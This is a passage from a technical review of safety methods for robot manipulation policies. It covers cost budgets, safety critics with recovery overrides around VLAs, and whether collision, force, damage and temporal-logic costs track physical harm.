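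The size of SafeVLA's budget for average cost helps explain why its worst rollout had a much lower cost than the task-only policy's. If SafeVLA's worst rollout had a cost close to 10, the task-only policy's worst had a cost of about 350. In a test of 200 rollouts, one rollout with a cost of 350 adds 1.75 to the average, which is about three quarters of the budget of about 2.3 for the object-finding task. A policy must therefore almost eliminate extreme rollouts to stay within the budget. Average budgets should work well when a disaster consists of hundreds of repeated collisions, each of which adds to the cost. They would do much less to prevent a disaster recorded as a single unit of cost, such as one blow to a gas canister. CVaR would have the same limitation because it is also calculated only from recorded costs.

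The claim that no rollout had a cost above 10 probably does not cover all three SafeVLA tasks, although Zhang and colleagues apply it to all test trajectories. The average cost on the fetching task was 8.08 in one set of results and 8.98 in another. With a maximum of 10, at least 80 per cent of fetching rollouts would have needed a violation, and most would have had costs close to the maximum. The correlation tests published with the cost distributions also imply a sample of about 190 rollouts. That would fit the test set of one task (171 to 200 rollouts) but not all three (543). If that task was object finding, where the average cost was 1.85, a maximum of 10 is plausible.

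Those tests check whether rollouts with high safety cost are also the ones that fail. The correlation between cost and success was −0.39 for the task-only policy and −0.18 for SafeVLA. The SafeVLA correlation had a p-value of 0.014, which misses the 1 per cent cut-off used by Zhang and colleagues, so they conclude that safety is largely decoupled from success. It would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the link looks weaker but not absent.

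Even on the most favourable reading, 200 rollouts without a cost above 10 are consistent with a true rate of 1.5 per cent. A policy that exceeded that cost in one rollout of a hundred would still have no such rollouts in a set of 200 about 13 per cent of the time. SafeVLA's result is good evidence that a tight average budget removes the more common extreme rollouts, but weak evidence about rarer ones.

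No one appears to have published a VLA trained under a CVaR constraint, though the field is growing fast and such a paper may exist. Tayal and Nambi describe existing safety fine-tuning for VLAs as relying mainly on penalties on expected cumulative cost, and Zhang and colleagues list CVaR as future work. Current training set-ups would supply too few complete rollouts for it. SafeVLA's settings collect 128 steps from each simulator per update, while a rollout can last 600 steps. Zeng and Dixit handle cut-off rollouts by adding a predicted value for the remainder, but that prediction is an average, so it understates the worst outcomes that could follow. SafeDojo's groups contain full imagined rollouts, but only 16 each, and the worst 5 per cent of 16 is less than one rollout.

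## Overriding risky actions with a safety critic and a recovery policy

The first three approaches change what the policy learns from. The fourth keeps the task objective unchanged and puts a second learned component between the policy and the robot's motors. A safety critic scores the risk of each action the policy proposes. If the predicted risk is low, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, a recovery policy moves the arm to a safer position and returns control to the original policy.

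In the mug task, the policy would still earn −1 per step and lose no reward for touching the wine glass, but the override would prevent most touches. The designer doesn't need a penalty weight, and the protection starts with the first rollout, whereas a multiplier responds only after violations have occurred.

### The critic's backup

The critic estimates how likely a violation is if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the policy then carries on. With a cost $c$ of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, its backup is

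$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the policy's next action. The factor $(1-c)$ stops the count at the first violation. An arm that leans on the glass for 30 steps therefore scores 1, not 30, and the value reads as a probability that shrinks with distance in time.

Suppose the arm will certainly hit the glass in three steps unless something intervenes. The table works backwards from the contact. The threshold is 0.65, the value *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses for a real robot inserting a USB plug.

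| Steps before contact | Risk with a discount of 0.99 | Risk with a discount of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

With a discount of 0.99, which SEVI uses, the override acts three steps before contact and would already have acted at 42 steps. With 0.8, it acts only one step before contact, when a moving arm may no longer be able to stop. Whether the value crosses the threshold also depends on how likely a collision is. If the policy hits the glass in only half of its possible continuations, the value three steps before contact is about 0.49 even with the higher discount, which is too low to trigger the override.

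This critic needs only yes-or-no labels, not the graded safety margin that the reachability critic in ShieldVLA needs, but it cannot distinguish a light scrape from a hard collision.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues introduced the combination of task policy, critic and separate recovery policy in *Recovery RL*, a 2020 preprint published in 2021. Their critic estimated risk over the rest of an episode. Around the same time, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2021) trained the critic to overestimate risk, to account for errors in its estimates. The word "recovery" can be misleading because many of these methods prevent failures and do not repair anything afterwards, as Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure-Aware RL*.

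### Acting when the critic lacks evidence

A critic that has never met a situation may still output a low risk for it. SEVI addresses this by having the critic report how much evidence supports each estimate. For every proposed action, the network outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from which the robot calculates

$$\text{risk} = \sigma(m), \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

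where $\sigma$ squeezes $m$ into the range from 0 to 1. The number $\nu$ works roughly like a count of supporting observations. The recovery policy takes over if the risk reaches one threshold or the uncertainty reaches another, 0.65 and 0.45 in the USB task.

For example, two proposed actions with $m = -1$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 1$ both have a risk of 0.27, well below the threshold. If $\nu$ is 10 for the first action and 1 for the second, their uncertainties are 0.05 and 0.5, so the robot executes the first but backs away instead of executing the second. During training, an extra loss term penalises the critic for assigning strong evidence to predictions that are far from their targets.

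Shithil and Liu checked that the critic's uncertainty estimate tracks missing data. They trained critics on 20, 100 and 200 recordings of the arm getting stuck between two ports, then tested them on 50 new recordings of the same failure. The uncertainty fell with each increase in training data. The usual alternative is an ensemble, which estimates uncertainty from how much several critics disagree. On the real robot, an ensemble of five took 8.2 milliseconds per decision and SEVI took 2.6, but both are fast enough because the robot chooses an action only every 100 milliseconds. The stronger reason to use SEVI is its accuracy. Under unfamiliar conditions in the USB task, its balanced accuracy (the average of the percentage of unsafe attempts flagged and the percentage of safe attempts not flagged) was 74 per cent, against 64 per cent for the ensemble.

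The recovery policy learns before online training starts. People steer the arm from near-failures back to safe positions, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times for the real one. An offline algorithm then trains the policy on these demonstrations to lower the critic's predicted risk while staying close to what the people did. Shithil and Liu avoid training it online because it would have to explore in situations where exploration does damage.

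### Accidents during training

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks and one real one. In simulation, the robot pulls the middle block out of a stack of three or carries a nut to a peg. In the real task, a Franka arm plugs in a USB connector while avoiding parts of a motherboard and excessive force. Each method trained on the real robot in three separate three-hour sessions. The success figures are for the final policy, and the unsafe-event figures are the average total per training run.

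| Method | Blocks: success / unsafe events | Nut: success / unsafe events | USB: success / unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 67% / 270 | 52% / 450 | 71% / 56 |
| Penalty on violations | 71% / 281 | 55% / 410 | 70% / 37 |
| Recovery with an ordinary critic | 75% / 220 | 61% / 358 | 68% / 35 |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 77% / 234 | 63% / 360 | 66% / 32 |
| SEVI, both thresholds | 81% / 154 | 67% / 310 | 83% / 15 |

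Compared with the ordinary recovery method, full SEVI had 30.0 per cent fewer unsafe events with the blocks, 13.4 per cent fewer with the nut and 57.1 per cent fewer with the USB plug. Both methods used the same recovery policy, so the difference comes from when it took over. Without the uncertainty threshold, SEVI's critic did about as well as the ordinary one, so the gain depends on that threshold.

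A gate with two triggers may intervene more often, and any method that interrupts more will have fewer accidents. SEVI's comparison does not hold the intervention rate fixed. Its prediction tests are somewhat reassuring, because full SEVI raised false alarms in 9 per cent of safe attempts in unfamiliar USB scenes, against 36 per cent for the risk-only version. But adding a trigger without changing the risk threshold cannot reduce false alarms, so the two versions presumably used different risk thresholds. The published thresholds are for full SEVI.

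Even the best result leaves 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes, compared with about one every three minutes without an override.

SEVI's task policy is a small network rather than a fine-tuned VLA. It starts from 50 demonstrations of a single task and outputs one action at a time. π0 outputs 50 actions at a time, so a critic would have to judge the whole chunk before the robot began to move, or interrupt it partway through. SEVI's critic also receives no instruction, so, like SafeVLA's costs, it cannot treat the glass differently when someone asks for it. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning a network with billions of parameters on recovery movements would erode skills it learned in pretraining.

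### Fine-tuning from demonstrations

Failure-Aware RL comes closer to the VLA setting because it starts from a policy pretrained on demonstrations, although that policy works from estimated object positions and not from images and instructions. Li and colleagues collect three sets of demonstrations, which show the task, escapes from near-failures, and failures. The last set helps to train a world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action. Before each step, the model imagines the task policy's next $H$ steps and adds up the predicted violations,

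$$C_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \hat{c}_i$$

and the recovery policy acts if the total exceeds a limit. Both the world model and the recovery policy stay frozen while PPO fine-tunes the task policy.

In four simulated tasks, such as pushing a fragile object around a wall or kicking a ball without losing it, the override reduced the number of episodes with a failure by 43.6 per cent on average. When Li and colleagues replaced the world model with Recovery RL's critic, which outputs a single number without predicting future steps, failures rose by between 14 and 92 per cent. The largest rise was in the ball task, and the smallest was well within the variation between runs. The absolute number of failures remained high, with the fragile object hitting the wall in 3,393 episodes over a million steps of fine-tuning.

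Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policies with constrained methods, including PPO with an adaptive multiplier, and these had far lower returns (421 against 4,594 on one pushing task). They suggest that standard safe reinforcement learning is fundamentally incompatible with a pretrained start. This claim is too strong, because SafeVLA improved a pretrained policy with the same algorithm, and Li and colleagues report the constrained methods' returns but not their number of failures.

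Li and colleagues report that failures fell by 73.1 per cent on a real Franka arm, with 50 training episodes for each of three tasks. They also report an 11.3 per cent rise in performance, which matches their policy's average gain over its starting point. The baseline without an override gained 15.0 per cent by the same calculation, but it started from lower returns and finished behind on two of the three tasks. Returns varied too much between attempts to tell from either comparison whether the override helped or slowed learning.

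In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the method on a different real arm, where a person could step in during training. Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 24.6 per cent. Final success also fell, from 81 to 77 per cent, a difference of four episodes out of 100 (20 per task). Deng and colleagues argue that safety critics are mainly defensive, because they react to danger but not to a robot that is safe but making no progress. Their own system, which triggers on lack of progress, reached 88 per cent success with 14.6 per cent human control.

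Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why an override can improve task performance as well as safety. It says that the improvement from each update exceeds the baseline's by at least

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{risk}}]\;\delta\;(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}}) - O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

where $p_{\text{risk}}$ is the chance that the policy proposes a risky action, $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ the chance that the recovery policy's action is itself unsafe, and $\delta$ how much better safe actions are for the task than risky ones. The theorem assumes that $\delta$ is positive. That is reasonable when a failure ends the task, as when the ball rolls out of reach. But in the mug example, the direct reach outscores the detour, so the assumption fails. The proof also treats a recovery movement as being as useful for the task as an average safe action, which is generous to a policy trained only to back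 away.

### Overrides around pretrained VLAs

An override can also be added to a trained VLA without training the policy further, as *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does with π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of an open VLA. A small network on top of a frozen vision-language model predicts how likely the arm is to collide or get stuck, and how soon. It makes the same two predictions for dropping or knocking over an object. About once a second, another small network chooses between carrying on, saving the arm's current position as a safe waypoint, and rolling back to a saved waypoint along a collision-checked path. After a rollback, SafeLoop queries the VLA again. Because these policies usually choose actions partly at random, the next attempt may take a different route.

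Over 384 simulated rollouts per method, this reduced collisions and similar hazards from 22.9 to 5.7 per cent of rollouts with OpenVLA-OFT and from 8.3 to 3.6 per cent with π0.5. With π0, Lou and colleagues compared several responses to predicted danger:

| Response with π0 | Success | Rollouts with an arm hazard | Rollouts with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
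| Sample a new action on the spot | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Roll back, using fixed thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| Roll back, using the learned chooser | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Moving the arm away worked much better than asking for another action from the same place. Stopping when danger appeared left almost no rollouts successful. The learned chooser improved only slightly on fixed thresholds. Object hazards fell by more than 20 points, but success barely changed. Either many of the hazards had not been preventing success, or the rescued rollouts failed for other reasons. On a real robot, for which Lou and colleagues retrained only the predictor, hazards fell by about 78 per cent across three household tasks.

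*CoFreeVLA* (Liu, Ou and Zhang, 2026) deals with a narrower danger, a two-armed robot hitting itself or the object it holds. Its estimator takes the VLA's next 16 actions and predicts the chance of a collision, the smallest gap between the arms and the time to contact. The estimator learned from 200,000 simulated samples labelled by a geometric collision checker, then from 350 real rollouts. The robot stops a plan when the risk exceeds 0.85 and resumes only once it has fallen to 0.30. Between those two levels, when the override is not active, the robot slows down. A risk of 0.5, for example, cuts its speed to about 41 per cent of normal. To recover, the robot adjusts its next few actions to lower the predicted risk.

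Averaged over five tasks and six different policies, the collision rate fell from 0.54 to 0.23 and success rose from 0.45 to 0.61. Several of the reported rates, such as 0.32 and 0.28, cannot come from the stated 30 trials, so they are best read as approximate. Liu and colleagues also took the system apart using one of the policies, RDT-1B:

| Version | Collision rate | Success rate | Blocked episodes that went on to succeed |
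|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0.62 | 0.40 | – |
| Blocking only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Blocking and recovery | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Full system | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

Blocking risky actions accounts for more than half of the fall in collisions, and recovery more than doubles the share of interrupted episodes that finish the task. With a single threshold for stopping and resuming, the robot kept switching between the two modes and spent 22 per cent of its steps blocked, compared with 10 per cent with separate thresholds.

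The shape of a robot's own arms is known in advance, so a conventional collision checker might do much of the critic's job, but Liu and colleagues did not compare their critic with one. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a collision checker with a learned monitor on a policy that predicts video along with its actions. The monitor scores the policy's predicted video of what each action chunk would do, while the checker was given exact object positions in simulation. At an equal rejection rate, the checker reduced the number of trials with an unwanted contact from 52 to 11 of 400, but reduced those with a dropped or slipping object only from 56 to 49. The monitor reduced trials with drops or slips to 25. A learned critic therefore seems most useful for dangers that can't be detected from geometry alone.

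### Detecting danger without a safe alternative

Shan and colleagues also ran the control that SEVI lacks, rejecting the same share of chunks at random as the monitor did. Over 80 trials in randomised scenes, hazards occurred in 27.5 per cent of trials with the policy alone, 25.0 per cent with random rejection, 10.0 per cent with the learned monitor and 3.8 per cent with a perfect detector. So the monitor's benefit comes mostly from rejecting the right chunks. Three trials with the perfect detector still had a hazard because the short retreat that replaced a rejected chunk did not always lead to safety.

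Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, examined this gap. A VLA can propose many different action chunks from one observation, so a filter might keep sampling until it finds a safe one. Bolla built the best possible filter of this kind. It copied the simulator's exact state, ran each of 16 candidate chunks forward and executed the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 were unsafe, the filter could also try two simple fallback movements, lifting the arm by about two centimetres or lifting it and moving away from the nearest object.

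The filter worked. On a set of long household tasks, the share of π0.5's episodes without a violation rose from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent, while task success fell from 88.0 to 83.0 per cent. But in 43 to 44 per cent of the decisions where the policy's first choice was unsafe, none of 64 candidates was safe. At 106 decisions where the first 16 had all failed, Bolla tried various ways out:

| What the robot tried | Decisions at which this opened up a safe option |
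|---|---|
| New random samples | 6% |
| A pause | 42% |
| Holding the arm still | 66% |
| Moving the arm first | 76% |

These figures help explain why SafeLoop's rollback beat resampling. They also support having a separate recovery movement. Removing the fallbacks from Bolla's filter lowered safety by 5.8 and 9.5 points on the two main benchmarks, while keeping them but no longer choosing among the policy's own candidates lowered it by only 0.8 and 3.5.

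Learned critics did much worse than the exact simulator. Bolla trained six of them to predict whether a chunk would cause a violation. Five received the chunk as input, and they separated dangerous from harmless decisions with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.864. The sixth received only the state and also scored 0.864, so the critics had mostly learned which situations are dangerous. When the five ranked the 16 chunks available in a single situation, they scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. When the first proposal was unsafe and a safe one existed, the best critic picked a safe one 56 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent by chance.

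This matters a good deal for CoFreeVLA, but less for SEVI or Failure-Aware RL, whose critics only have to evaluate one proposed action and then trigger a recovery policy. In CoFreeVLA, the robot executes the lowest-risk candidate action and recovers by following the estimator's gradient, so an estimator that detects only that the arms are in a dangerous position gives no useful direction.

Shan and colleagues' monitor does seem to use the proposed action, since its balanced accuracy dropped by 36.8 points when they gave it an action chunk from a different situation. They had trained it on chunks altered to cause accidents, which differ more from safe chunks than a policy's own samples differ from each other. This may make the distinction easier to learn and the test easier to pass. Bolla's results come from simulation with critics trained on one policy, so better data could change them. The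 exact filter is no substitute on a real robot, because it needed 5 to 8 seconds for each unsafe decision, while the robot executes half a chunk in a quarter of a second. On one benchmark, a typical error of about three millimetres in the object positions also removed 70 per cent of the filter's benefit.

### Scarce failure data

A safety critic learns from examples of unsafe actions, and a competent policy produces few. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in Bolla's training data offered both a safe and an unsafe action chunk. SEVI's critic missed 43 per cent of the unsafe attempts in the USB task with unfamiliar objects and cable layouts, and 52 per cent in the nut task with shifted positions. Its uncertainty threshold helped, since the ordinary critic missed 49 and 62 per cent. But a critic can be confidently wrong about a new object that resembles a familiar one, and an uncertainty estimate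 from the same network offers limited protection against such errors.

One way to collect failure data is to cause failures deliberately. For Failure-Aware RL, people steered the real robot into the kinds of failure it was likely to meet, which took 10 to 20 minutes per task. Shan and colleagues automated this by disturbing expert movements, executing the altered movements and labelling the outcomes, which produced 25,434 examples, 7,392 of them hazardous. On the tasks in that data, their monitor cut the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0 to 10.8 per cent, a 60 per cent reduction. On four other tasks, the share fell from 29.8 to 17.3 per cent, a 42 per cent reduction. After the monitor was trained on 258 more examples checked by people, hazards in staged tests on a real arm fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs.

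A designer could instead lower the thresholds and accept more false alarms, much as conservative safety critics do by design. But false alarms interfere with tasks that require close proximity. CoFreeVLA interrupted one robot as it pulled the cap off a pen, which requires bringing its two hands together, and the attempt failed.

### Whether the policy learns to rely on the override

If the override always keeps the arm from hitting the glass, the policy may never learn to avoid the glass on its own. Suppose the policy reaches straight across and the recovery policy lifts the arm over the glass, adding five steps to the rollout. The rollout scores −85, better than −100 for the detour, so training on the task reward teaches the policy to head for the glass and rely on the override. If the override instead interrupts twice and adds 15 steps each time, the score is −110 and the policy has a reason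 to take the detour. Whether the policy learns to act safely without the override therefore depends on how many steps the override adds, which nobody chose as a safety incentive.

SEVI records the action that the robot executed, so after an override the data contain the recovery movement and not the policy's rejected proposal. The policy can learn from the better movement, but it gets no signal that its own choice was unacceptable. Storing the rejected proposal together with what followed would teach the policy that such proposals set the robot back. Failure-Aware RL also trains on the recovery actions, but it uses PPO, an algorithm whose estimates assume that the policy chose the actions itself. SEVI's training algorithm does not need that assumption.

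There is little evidence that policies learn to act safely without the override. In the one USB training run that Shithil and Liu plot, the share of overridden actions falls as success improves, which suggests that the policy was learning to propose acceptable movements. A direct test would switch off the override after training and count the violations. Neither SEVI nor Failure-Aware RL reports such a test, because both count unsafe events only during training. Until someone runs one, developers should assume that a deployed robot still needs the critic and the recovery policy.

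Liu and colleagues keep the override but also fine-tune the VLA to imitate demonstrated actions, weighting each action by $e^{-\kappa r}$, where $r$ is its predicted risk. If $\kappa$ were 3, an action with a risk of 0.1 would have a weight of 0.74, and one with a risk of 0.8 would have a weight of 0.09. With the override still active, this fine-tuning lowered the collision rate in their RDT-1B test from 0.34 to 0.29. However, the task policy's training now depends on the safety estimate, which gives up part of the original idea.

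### Damage that a retreat cannot undo

SafeLoop can roll back the arm but cannot reverse changes to the scene, such as a broken glass. Lou and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that a policy which makes the same mistake every time may repeat it after each rollback. In simulation, SafeLoop restores a saved state when it cannot move the joints back. If that state includes the objects, the simulated results benefit from a reset that no physical robot can perform.

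An override therefore has to come early enough to prevent the damage. When Lou and colleagues tested SAFE, an earlier failure detector for VLAs, its risk score often rose only after the robot had dropped the object. SafeLoop predicts such events but decides only once a second, and an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second covers most of the distance to a nearby glass between decisions. SEVI checks every action, or ten times a second in the USB task. In unsafe attempts, its first alarm came on average about a quarter of the way through the time allowed, but Shithil and Liu do not report how long before the damage that was.

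## Do the measured costs track physical harm?

All four approaches reduce whatever cost they receive. If the cost leaves out how hard the arm hits the wine glass, a policy can stay within its budget and still break the glass. Researchers mostly measure four kinds of event:

| Cost | Signal | Simple formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | The simulator's list of touching bodies; on a real robot, a jump in measured force or joint torque | 1 at each step with an unwanted contact | How hard the contact was |
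| Contact force | Simulated contact forces; a sensor in the wrist or fingers | $\max(0, F - F_{\max})$ | Whether the force acts through a flat palm or a sharp edge, and contacts that the sensor cannot feel |
| Object damage | Forces, temperatures and liquid, with a fragility setting for each object | Loss of an object's "health" | Errors in the fragility settings |
| Workspace violation | Positions of the robot's parts and of anything it carries | 1 while any part is in a forbidden region | Harm outside the region |

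SafeVLA's cost is a count of violations and SafeDojo's is a predicted probability of contact, so neither depends on force.

### A brush, a smash and a scrape

Suppose a robot that takes 20 actions a second touches the glass in one of three ways. It brushes the glass with 2 newtons for three steps, hits it with 60 newtons for one step, or scrapes it with 2 newtons for 40 steps. The table below scores these events with two simple costs and with rules from two simulation benchmarks. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety et al., 2026) converts forces into damage to each object. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) flags contact between things that should not touch, but only after it has lasted more than 20 steps.

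| Cost | Brush | Smash | Scrape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in contact | 3 | 1 | 40 |
| Steps above 20 newtons | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OopsieVerse damage to a wine glass, out of 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Violations of SafeManip's contact rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting steps in contact gives the smash the lowest cost of the three events and the harmless scrape a cost 40 times as high. Training against this count would favour a short, hard blow over a gentle touch that lasts longer. Assigning a cost of one to each event instead would stop the scrape from dominating, but the brush and the smash would have the same cost.

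SafeManip's contact rule also misses a smash that falls within its 20-step tolerance. Huang and colleagues set that tolerance at the 90th percentile of the contact durations they had measured, so that brief grazes would not count. To check their monitors, they ran them on human demonstrations, and a reviewer agreed with the monitors on all 81 violations they flagged and on 19 cases they passed. This is good evidence that the monitors raise few false alarms. It is much weaker evidence about short, hard blows, because the monitors would pass them, and the reviewer checked only 19 passed cases.

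### How speed changes an impact

A moving arm's speed gives a rough estimate of how hard it will hit something. Treat the arm and the object as two masses with a spring between them. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed all the energy of their approach:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1 + m_2}$$

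Here $v$ is the approach speed, $k$ is the contact stiffness, and $\mu$ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses.

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, models the chest as a 40-kilogram mass with a stiffness $k$ of 25 newtons per millimetre. If the moving part of the arm acts like a 10-kilogram mass when it hits a person's chest, the reduced mass $\mu$ is 8 kilograms and $\sqrt{\mu k}$ is about 447 newton-seconds per metre.

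| Speed | Peak force | Energy absorbed | A binary collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 112 N | 0.25 J | 1 |
| 0.75 m/s | 335 N | 2.25 J | 1 |

The specification limits force on the chest to 140 newtons for sustained pressing and 280 newtons for a brief impact. The slower arm stays under both limits and the faster one exceeds both, yet a binary cost treats the two impacts as equal. The limits vary by body part and fall to 65 newtons for sustained pressing on the face. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated this guidance. Both documents concern workplaces, so they are only a starting point for household robots.

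Contact force also depends on what is behind the object. A free-standing 0.2-kilogram glass can move when the arm hits it, so its reduced mass with the arm is about 0.2 kilograms. If the glass is against a wall, it can't move, and the reduced mass rises to nearly the full 10 kilograms of the arm. At the same speed and stiffness, the force is about seven times as great.

### Manipulation needs contact

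A drone or a delivery robot can treat every contact as a failure, but an arm has to touch things to do its job. To fetch the mug, the gripper must squeeze it, and the mug must slide or lift off the table. A cost for all contact would therefore discourage the task itself. The cost has to specify which objects may touch and how hard, for example

$$c_t = \sum_{i,j} \max\big(0,\; F_{ij}(t) - F^{\max}_{ij}\big)$$

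where $F_{ij}$ is the force between objects $i$ and $j$, and $F^{\max}_{ij}$ is the most that this pair may exert on each other. When the instruction is to fetch the mug, the limit might be 20 newtons for the gripper and the mug and zero for anything that touches the glass. If someone asks for the glass, the limit for the gripper and the glass has to rise, so this cost depends on the instruction.

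SafeManip does a good job of identifying which objects the robot is supposed to handle, based on the task's success condition. It permits contact between the robot and those objects, between a held object and its destination, and so on. Any other contact that lasts long enough is a violation. But permitted contacts have no force limit, so the robot could crack a mug by squeezing it without violating this rule.

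*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes contacts by the role of each object. The gripper must touch its target, but a carried object must not touch a protected one. The benchmark ignores contacts that are weaker than 0.1 newtons, about the weight of a ten-gram object, or that do not last for several frames. The force threshold removes simulator noise. It is far too low to separate harmless touches from harmful ones, although the benchmark also checks whether objects have moved, tilted or fallen.

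### From force to damage

OopsieVerse goes furthest towards measuring harm itself. Every object starts with a health of 100, and the software subtracts damage at each step. For mechanical damage it splits the contact force on an object into two parts, $F_\parallel$ along the direction in which the object is accelerating and $F_\perp$ across it. A blow shows up mostly in the first part and a steady squeeze mostly in the second. The damage is

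$$d = \Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\; 0\big)$$

where $E$ is the load that the object tolerates, $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage grows beyond it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight blows and squeezes. For a wine glass the settings are $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $E = 15$ and $\Lambda = 100$. If forces are in newtons, two fingers that each press with 14 newtons produce a load of $0.5 \times 28 = 14$ and do no damage. At 16 newtons each, the load is 16 and the glass loses all its health in one step.

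The same settings for other objects show how much the model's behaviour varies:

| Object | Impact at which damage begins | Impact that destroys the object in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 15 | 16 |
| Plate | 50 | 60 |
| Coffee cup | 150 | 250 |

The damage model is continuous, but for a wine glass the cost jumps from almost zero at an impact of 14 newtons to almost its maximum at 16. This is reasonable, since glass tends to either break or stay intact, but it gives a learning algorithm little warning that it is nearing a damaging force.

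Heat and liquid damage work similarly. A laptop, for example, tolerates contact with 20 simulated droplets and loses 5 points of health per step for each additional droplet. Only one of the benchmark's two simulators supports these kinds of damage, because the other does not model temperature or fluids.

The numbers are estimates that people entered by hand. Balaji and colleagues describe the model as an approximation and suggest that users start from a similar object's settings and adjust them. The formula has no term for the length of a simulation step, so halving the step would double the damage from the same sustained push unless someone also changed $\Lambda$. All objects have the same maximum health, so destroying a laptop counts no more than destroying a plate. A destroyed glass stays whole in the simulation, so it leaves no shards on the table for the robot or a person to touch later.

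Some evidence suggests that the signal is useful anyway. Balaji and colleagues trained two sets of imitation policies in simulation, one on demonstrations collected without damage readings and one on demonstrations that excluded every episode in which any object's health fell below 95. They then tested both on a real arm, which had to shelve a cereal box beside fragile objects or pour water near a laptop. Over 20 trials each, unsafe behaviour such as toppling a bottle or wetting the laptop fell from 75 per cent with the unfiltered policies to 15 per cent with the filtered ones, and safe completion rose from 5 to 65 per cent. People judged the outcomes by eye, so the trials support the choice of which behaviour to avoid but do not test whether 15 newtons is the right limit for a glass.

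Damage can also serve directly as a training cost. In one simulated task, a robot trained to put down a plate with only the task reward learned to drop it, because that was the quickest way to bring the plate close to the target. With a fixed penalty on damage, more than 80 per cent of its attempts were safe and successful, compared with almost none without the penalty. Balaji and colleagues show how to turn damage into a CMDP cost with a budget, but their experiments all use fixed penalties.

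### Regions and clearances

Workspace costs are the easiest to measure on a real robot, because joint angles give the position of every part of the arm. The usual cost is 1 while any part is inside the forbidden region, but it could instead increase with how far inside the part is. Either way, the calculation must include whatever the robot is holding, since a long knife can enter the region while the gripper stays outside.

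Some benchmarks use distances instead of fixed regions. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches true-or-false safety conditions to each task, such as a minimum gap between the robot and an obstacle, and checks them at every step. Its 75 tasks fall into five groups: grasping objects in a safe place, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding a human hand that holds an object, and recognising unsafe instructions. The hand group is useful because a hand curled around a cup is much harder to avoid than a box.

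A clearance rule gives an earlier warning than a contact rule, which matters when a single contact could hurt someone. It can also penalize harmless movements. With a minimum gap of five centimetres, a slow pass at four centimetres incurs the same cost as a fast one, and the robot may be unable to fetch a mug three centimetres from a glass without a violation. SafeStage makes its monitored regions depend on what the robot is doing. Carrying a dumbbell above a pair of glasses is hazardous even without contact, because the robot might drop it, so the benchmark monitors a volume around and above the glasses while the robot carries the dumbbell.

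### Rules about order

Some harms depend on the order of events. It is unsafe for a gripper to touch raw chicken and then a clean plate, but either moment alone would look normal. *MANIGUARD* (2026) notes that safety tests built on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, mainly check conditions on one state at a time, so they give limited support for rules about order.

SafeManip writes its rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. The rule for a stable grasp is

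$$\Box\big(\text{grasped} \to (\text{stable} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{released})\big)$$

The box means "at every step" and $\mathsf{U}$ means "until", so whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it. Software turns each rule into a small state machine. For this rule, the machine starts checking when a grasp begins and records a violation if the object slips before the robot releases it. A companion rule specifies when the situation has recovered. The machine then resets, so it can count separate slips in one rollout and record how long each lasted.

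This separates the number of violations from their duration, which a step count mixes together. Huang and colleagues also divide the number of violations by the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. Without this division, a robot that never picks up the glass looks very safe because it cannot drop it. A budget on cumulative cost therefore gives a policy some incentive to avoid picking up the glass.

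In a CMDP, the cost at each step must depend only on the current state and action, but under a rule like this, whether touching the plate is a violation depends on what the gripper touched a minute ago. Giving the policy and its critics the machine's state solves this, because that state summarises the relevant history. Otherwise, a VLA that sees only the latest camera images would incur costs it cannot predict.

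The scenes can also create violations. SafeManip recorded between 1.15 and 1.96 contamination violations for every opportunity, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, many of which begin with raw food already touching boards and plates. A policy that copies the human demonstrations exactly still breaks the rule. In constrained training, a cost that no policy can bring under its budget would make the multiplier rise indefinitely, so a designer has to find and remove such costs before training.

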